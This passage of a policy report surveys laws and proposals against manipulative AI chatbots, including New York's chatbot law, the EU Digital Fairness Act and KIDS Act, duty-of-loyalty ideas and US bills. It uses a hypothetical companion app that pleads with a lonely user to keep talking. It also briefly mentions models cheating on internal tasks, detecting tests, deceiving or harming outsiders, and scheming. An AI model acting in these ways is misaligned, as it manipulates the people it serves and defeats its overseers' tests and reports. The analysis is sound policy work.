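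States often respond to First Amendment objections by saying that they are regulating a product's design, an argument that partly succeeded in *Garcia*. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, rejects this argument in its challenge to a South Carolina law that requires websites to take reasonable care to protect minors. It argues that "characterizing speech as a tort does not change the First Amendment."

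New York's law is vulnerable to that objection because it calls its twelve prohibitions "design features" but defines nine of them by a chatbot's output. The limit on using what users confided earlier regulates design in the ordinary sense, while the ban on flattery regulates words. A court could strike down one and keep the other, because under the law the rest stays in force if a judge finds part of it invalid.

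Courts have disagreed about similar laws for social media. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025), a federal judge in December 2025 blocked an Arkansas law against designs, algorithms and features that platforms know can cause harm, finding that it probably prohibited too much protected speech. But in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis, who criticize that decision in *netchoice*, attribute it to "moral panic". A California judge also refused in August to block the state's limits on addictive feeds.

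Laws that only require disclosure also face legal challenges. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a judge stopped Colorado from making platforms tell minors about health effects. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over its warning labels for social media (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). That suit does not challenge New York's chatbot law.

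Another dispute concerns intent. Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use its technology to create a fake nude image, whatever the company intended. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that a federal appeals court is reviewing the law and may settle what state of mind Minnesota has to prove. The decision won't bind New York courts, but that state's chatbot law doesn't require intent either, so companies would cite a ruling against Minnesota.

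State laws against a chatbot's false claims about itself are probably the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Juno's statement that it would be lonely is arguably such a claim. A ban on opinions or praise is much harder to defend on that basis.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

State laws also face opposition from the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 aimed to curb state regulation of AI and created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, as the ABA Journal reports. According to Ho (2026), in *78 State Chatbot Bills. 58 Lawsuits*, the Commerce Department was also told to identify state AI laws that it considered burdensome, and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them, both by 11 March 2026. The FTC published only a proposal, on 1 July.

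An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down or find that it conflicts with federal law. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but that case is on hold and Colorado has replaced the law. Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws. Levy reported in October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, while states kept passing laws despite Trump's warnings.

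The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave child-safety protections in place. If Congress passed such a law, New York could probably keep its rules for children, but states might lose the power to protect Dana.

### The cost of broad rules

Opponents also warn that these laws will deprive people of useful products. The Business Council argued in May that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from important online tools, including educational and research tools they use every day.

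In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally against laws written for particular technologies. He says that legislators can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good detailed rules, and that agencies then struggle to update them. Large companies care more about the details than voters do, so they tend to shape the rules in their own favour. He would instead have courts apply general laws case by case.

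His warning about large companies is credible, because technology companies have already tried to write exemptions for their products into chatbot bills. But his alternative works least well when the harm is hardest to prove. A court applying general law to Juno would still have to decide whether the plea caused Dana to stay and whether losing an hour of her time is an injury. New York's legislature avoided those questions by banning certain outputs, but the ban also covers some harmless ones.

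A small company might sell a maths tutor, built on a general-purpose model, that tells pupils their work is brilliant and chats about football if they ask. Because the tutor can discuss other topics, it wouldn't qualify for the law's exemption for research and technical help. The company could restrict the tutor to maths, remove the praise, pay for age checks or stop serving New York. A large developer could afford age checks more easily. The law's effect on such products will depend largely on whether the attorney general defines flattery sensibly in regulations.

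## What proposals would close the gaps?

New York's ban on particular outputs protects only children. The most developed proposal that would also protect adults like Dana is the European Commission's Digital Fairness Act (DFA), published on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force.

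The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 but keep the substance of its rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Those rules would move into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. The proposal says the directive's principles remain useful but predate the "data and attention economy", so it adds a chapter on online practices such as dark patterns and addictive design.

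### Article 10's ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. It does not mention intent or significant harm. Much of the wording comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA) ban on dark patterns, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, without the exemptions in the DSA ban. It would therefore cover Juno's company.

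An annex lists ten designs that would be illegal whatever their effect. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and welcomes the list because regulators have struggled to prove case by case that such designs are unfair.

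The Commission could extend the list by *delegated act*, a rule that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues support this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist of unfair practices, not just the digital ones. Only legislators may decide the essential elements of an EU law, so a company could legally challenge a new outright ban added this way by arguing that it is one of them.

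The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes these fines to a separate proposed enforcement reform, which legislators could weaken or reject.

### Would Article 10 cover what a model says?

Article 10 clearly covers buttons, menus and countdown timers, but whether it covers a sentence that a model generates is less clear. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including an app. If the DFA's definition is equally broad, Juno is an interface, and the company "operates" it whenever the model replies. The company would argue that a rule on interfaces concerns how a product presents choices, not the content of its conversations.

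That argument seems weak in Juno's case, because the company tuned the model to keep people talking, which is a design decision. It is stronger for the shop's chatbot that gave the wrong deadline for returning a coat, since nobody designed it to do so. But the existing rule on misleading practices already covers that error, and the DFA would keep the rule.

The DFA would also make it clear that an authority could act on Dana's lost hour alone. Sibony and colleagues note that the DFA defines continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which until now has been only the Commission's interpretation. However, the word "otherwise" in Article 10 suggests that manipulation counts only if it distorts economic behaviour. On that reading, the DFA would not help the tenant who missed her court deadline or someone whose companion app persuaded her to stop calling her sister.

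Critics disagree about how the DFA treats vulnerable people. Authorities could consider a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, since less grave conditions such as exhaustion or loneliness can also change how a person responds to pressure. Dana's divorce would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not.

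The DFA would do little about accurate but exploitative offers. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader uses sensitive data, such as health records, or knows the customer is a minor. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission in its impact assessment preferred a wider ban on advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it. The travel site that sold insurance to an anxious customer would probably comply with Article 12 if it inferred his anxiety from past sales, so an authority would have to rely on Article 10.

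### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 would mainly require companies to let adults turn off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app every day) and certain AI interactions.

The Commission considered a stricter rule that would have switched such features off by default for everyone, but Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in, although people who answer such consultations are unlikely to be a random sample. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was asked why adults would not get the ban proposed for children. She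 said that many like these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens in Parliament, predicts a new "stupid cookie banner".

Research on cookie banners supports her concern. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that moving the refusal option from a banner's first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A company that earns money from a feature has an incentive to make it tedious to turn off, although the DFA also bans interface designs that undermine its other rules.

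A platform can turn off autoplay by changing a setting, but a chatbot's tendency to plead is harder to turn off because it isn't a separate component. Juno's company would have to instruct the model not to plead, which may not work reliably, or run a second model tuned differently. A regulator would therefore need to test the chatbot with the switch on and off.

An off switch also doesn't change the company's objective, so the company could replace the pleading with another tactic. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief published before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. EDRi's adviser worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against claims of manipulation. Legislators could prevent that by adding a sentence that rules out this defence.

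### Shopping agents with a conflict of interest

Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as an AI agent that books flights. When first using the software, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. Whatever she chose, the agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest, such as its provider earning money for proposing a purchase, and get her confirmation. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the law firm William Fry calls this "a duty of loyalty" written as a product specification.

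The rule would be fairly easy to enforce. If an agent books a €300 flight without asking and its provider receives €9 from the airline, the payment records and the booking log prove the violation. But the rule covers only contracts, and it exempts financial services, which in EU consumer law include insurance, so an agent that earned commission on travel insurance would not have to ask first under this article.

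### Stricter rules for children

The Commission had already proposed a separate law for minors, the KIDS Act, on 17 September, but it is not law either. Under Article 14, providers of companion apps and general-purpose chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports Virkkunen's summary that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

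By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. That exception would let it remember that a child had mentioned suicide two days earlier. New York's law appears to prohibit this. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and, except for the smallest companies, monitor them afterwards.

Because Article 14 concerns dependency, it could cover a series of messages that look harmless individually. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely, tells her it missed her and encourages her to come back. He doubts that a provider can predict when attachment will become dependency, and notes that Article 14 does not expressly deal with training, which may produce such behaviour.

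According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, these rules would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them for chatbots. The DSA's authorities would oversee social media platforms, which could not use features likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds. Galissaire warns that a single feature might fall under the DSA, the AI Act, the KIDS Act and consumer law at once, so the authorities would have to coordinate closely.

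*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Together they would ban certain addictive features for children and let adults turn them off. EDRi objects that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, and that rules only for minors lead to more age checks.

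### Six further proposals

Campaigners and scholars have suggested other changes, most of which have no agreed legal text. The table shows the form each would probably take.

| Proposal | Gap it would close | What someone would have to prove | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or cumulative harm threshold in the AI Act | Small losses to many people, and manipulation outside commerce | A banned technique, distorted behaviour and some harm, or a large total harm | AI Office and national authorities |
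| Duty of loyalty | Products that work against the people who rely on them | Reliance on the company, and a design that conflicts with users' interests | Regulators, possibly users |
| Conduct rules for adults | Emotional pressure on adults | That the chatbot did what the rule forbids | Attorneys general, consumer authorities |
| Mandatory testing and audits | Evidence that only companies have | That a company skipped a test, failed it or misreported it | Regulator that accredits the auditors |
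| Disclosure of optimisation targets | Hidden objectives | That the published target differs from the real one | Consumer and platform regulators |
| Wider incident reporting | Deception and coercion by agents below the catastrophic level | That a reportable event occurred and the company did not report it | Existing incident offices |

### A lower harm threshold

The EU could amend the AI Act's ban on manipulation to cover less serious harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered physical or psychological harm without requiring it to be "significant", but left out financial loss. Legislators could delete "significant" from the ban, or keep it and add up the harm across people and over time. If a total loss of €1 million counted as significant, the ban could cover the shopping assistant that cost two million people €5 each. Psychological harm is harder to add up, because nobody knows how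 many lost evenings equal one case of depression.

A lower threshold would expose many more companies to fines of 7% of turnover, possibly for trivial effects. The EU could set a lower maximum fine for less serious harm, which would also weaken the Commission's reason for reading the ban narrowly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against small losses to many people, but only if those losses outweigh the practice's benefits. A European rule that didn't weigh harm against benefits could cover many more practices.

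If the DFA passes, it will cover most small commercial harms anyway. A lower threshold would then make the most difference outside commerce, for instance where a chatbot covertly changes people's political views.

### A duty of loyalty

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies should not use people's data, or design products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. Lawyers and trustees have similar duties. Richards and Hartzog have since proposed combining a general duty of loyalty with specific rules, including one on how companies influence people.

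Such a duty would suit Juno well because a regulator could ask whether the company had put its own interest in longer conversations ahead of its users' interests, without having to decide whether "I'll be lonely" was a lie, a threat or a manipulative technique. An internal trial showing that such pleas increased the minutes users spent talking and reduced their sleep would be very strong evidence.

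This duty is hard to apply because people disagree about what is good for them. Dana might say that the extra hour comforted her, and a judge should be slow to overrule her. It would help to look at users as a group and ask, for example, how many wanted to stop but didn't. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another objection to Jack Balkin's similar proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". They pointed out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the conduct that loyalty to users would forbid. A statute could give the duty to users priority, but the wording would have to be clear.

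Some evidence from financial advice suggests that a broad duty can improve what customers get. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product, in American states with different rules for brokers. Risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher where brokers owed clients a fiduciary duty, which includes loyalty. Courts might apply the duty less consistently to chatbots, because returns are much easier to measure than whether a companion app is good for someone.

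### Letting adults leave

Legislators could follow China's draft rules and require a chatbot to end the conversation once an adult clearly says she is leaving, rather than extend New York's twelve prohibitions to adults. The chatbot could say goodbye but not plead, ask a question or promise one more piece of news. An inspector could easily test compliance by saying goodbye a few hundred times and checking the replies.

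The rule would need a safety exception, because "goodbye" can be a sign that someone is considering suicide. It would also have to allow for misunderstandings, such as when a character in a story says he is leaving, or when a user says she ought to go to bed and then asks another question.

Free-speech objections should be weaker here than against a ban on flattery, since the user has asked to end the conversation. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. A court might distinguish unwanted mail from an app the user chose to open, but the principle that a listener can refuse further messages would help the state.

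A rule about leaving a conversation with an AI would work like the laws that already protect adults who want to stop paying for something. A 2010 US statute requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about its Prime subscriptions, partly over a cancellation process that the FTC called deliberately difficult.

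### Tests and audits

A law could require outside testers to measure manipulation before a company releases a chatbot and again after major updates. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks for independent verification of the protections for children in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026). Testing the finished product would show more than California's audits, which mainly cover companies' procedures.

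The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For another group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. A chatbot law could copy all three measures.

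It would still have to deal with models that recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pass them, and researchers at West Virginia University found much higher emissions when they measured cars on the road. The closest equivalent to a road test for chatbots is to read ordinary conversations, and users could reduce the privacy problem by volunteering theirs. Dana, for example, could obtain her conversations under the GDPR and give a copy to an auditor. A few hundred volunteers could reveal behaviour that tests miss, although they would not be a representative sample.

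Testing would cost small companies proportionately more. One solution would be to test only products with more than a certain number of users, and let companies that rent a model rely on its developer's results unless they have tuned or instructed it differently. Juno's company has tuned its model, so it would need its own test.

### Publishing the target

A rule could require a company to publish the measures it uses to decide whether to release a new version, and to give regulators the trial results. Juno's company would then have to list daily minutes per user. The main objections are that a rival could learn from the information and that the company could choose a flattering description. The second objection is less serious than it looks, because a published target is a statement about the product. If Juno's company claimed to optimise for wellbeing but released whichever version kept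 people using it longest, the FTC could pursue it for deception under existing law.

Telling users directly may do less good, and could even do harm. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. So regulators and researchers should get the information even if most users never read it.

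### Reporting smaller incidents

States could lower the threshold for reporting AI incidents without overwhelming a small office, perhaps by borrowing from American regulation of medical devices. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries individually, but the Food and Drug Administration lets many of them group similar, less serious malfunctions into quarterly summaries.

An AI law could require an individual report whenever a model deceives, threatens or harms someone outside the company, which would include the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the attack on the matplotlib volunteer. The company could report a model's cheating on internal tasks as a quarterly total, along with the number of tasks checked, so that officials could calculate a rate. The duty should also apply to companies that use agents. Otherwise, the insurer whose agents approve claims without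 reading the medical records would still not have to report it.

Serious problems can stay hidden if only the agency sees the summaries. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that an earlier FDA programme had kept more than a million reports out of the agency's public database, including many about faulty surgical staplers. The FDA then ended the programme. Companies may also avoid looking for misconduct they would have to report. Aviation deals with this by giving pilots limited protection from penalties if they promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and an AI version would need similar exceptions.

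### Three bills in Congress

Several federal bills would address parts of the problem. None of the three below appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

- **The GUARD Act**, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require chatbots to check every user's age. Chatbots would also have to state that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce it.
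- **The AI LEAD Act**, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would make AI systems products under a new federal liability law. Injured people could sue, as could federal and state attorneys general.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, also from Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a testing programme in the Department of Energy before release. The programme would look for loss of control and scheming by models, among other dangers.

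The GUARD Act would make the case of a fourteen-year-old using Juno simple, because the company could not offer her the app. It would remind Dana more often of something she already knows. It would also deprive teenagers of companions that might help them, and require all adults to prove their age, which would reduce their privacy.

The AI LEAD Act would do more for adults. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, emotional distress and highly offensive distortion of a person's behaviour. The evicted tenant could therefore sue without arguing about whether a chatbot is a product or whether a wrong answer is advertising. She would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, for example because the developer could have used a reasonable safer design, and that the defect caused her to lose her home. Developers would worry, with some reason, about the cost of lawsuits. In the 1980s,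 suits over the whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the American market, and Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation scheme.

The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to dealing with goals that emerge in training. Its main drawback is that it would let a government department decide whether a company may release a model. It also would not cover smaller models tuned to hold people's attention, so it would not affect Juno unless the company had built a frontier model.

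### Would enforcement do more?

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission during its consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that the existing rules are enough, according to Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. In February 2026, lawyers at the Irish firm A&L Goodbody suggested that the planned act might be "unnecessary or, at least in part, duplicative", as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *ALG questions need for fresh EU digital law* (2026). The firm's own article, *Digital Fairness Act*, points out that recent consumer reforms are still settling in, while cross-border investigations and class actions are already increasing.

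Companies that would have to comply have a stake in the outcome, but some of their critics partly agree with them. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but complains that the law hasn't stopped it. Since 2005, EU law has specifically prohibited false claims that an offer is about to end. Yet when the Commission and national authorities checked 399 online shops in 2022, they found fake countdown timers on 42 of them. A new blacklist won't help much if authorities enforce it as loosely as the existing one.

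The money at stake is uncertain. RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act* gives the Commission's earlier estimate that harmful online practices cost consumers €7.9 billion a year. The DFA's impact assessment estimates that the Act's measures could prevent losses of €13.7 billion a year, which is more than the earlier total, but this figure includes the value of lost time, so the two are not directly comparable. Neither is a reliable basis for comparing new rules with better enforcement.

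Enforcement has achieved a great deal where general law already applied. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps after the states sued mainly under old consumer protection statutes. But enforcement can't create a missing rule. More investigators wouldn't make the tenant's missed court deadline a transactional decision, or make New York's ban on emotional appeals apply to Dana.

In Europe, better enforcement depends partly on new rules. The Commission can enforce consumer law itself only if that law applies directly, which a directive generally doesn't. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog gives this as the more important reason for turning the 2005 directive into a regulation. The Commission could then pursue a large companion app in one case instead of relying on authorities in up to 27 countries. It would also need enough staff, and its TikTok case suggests that even one investigation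 can take years.
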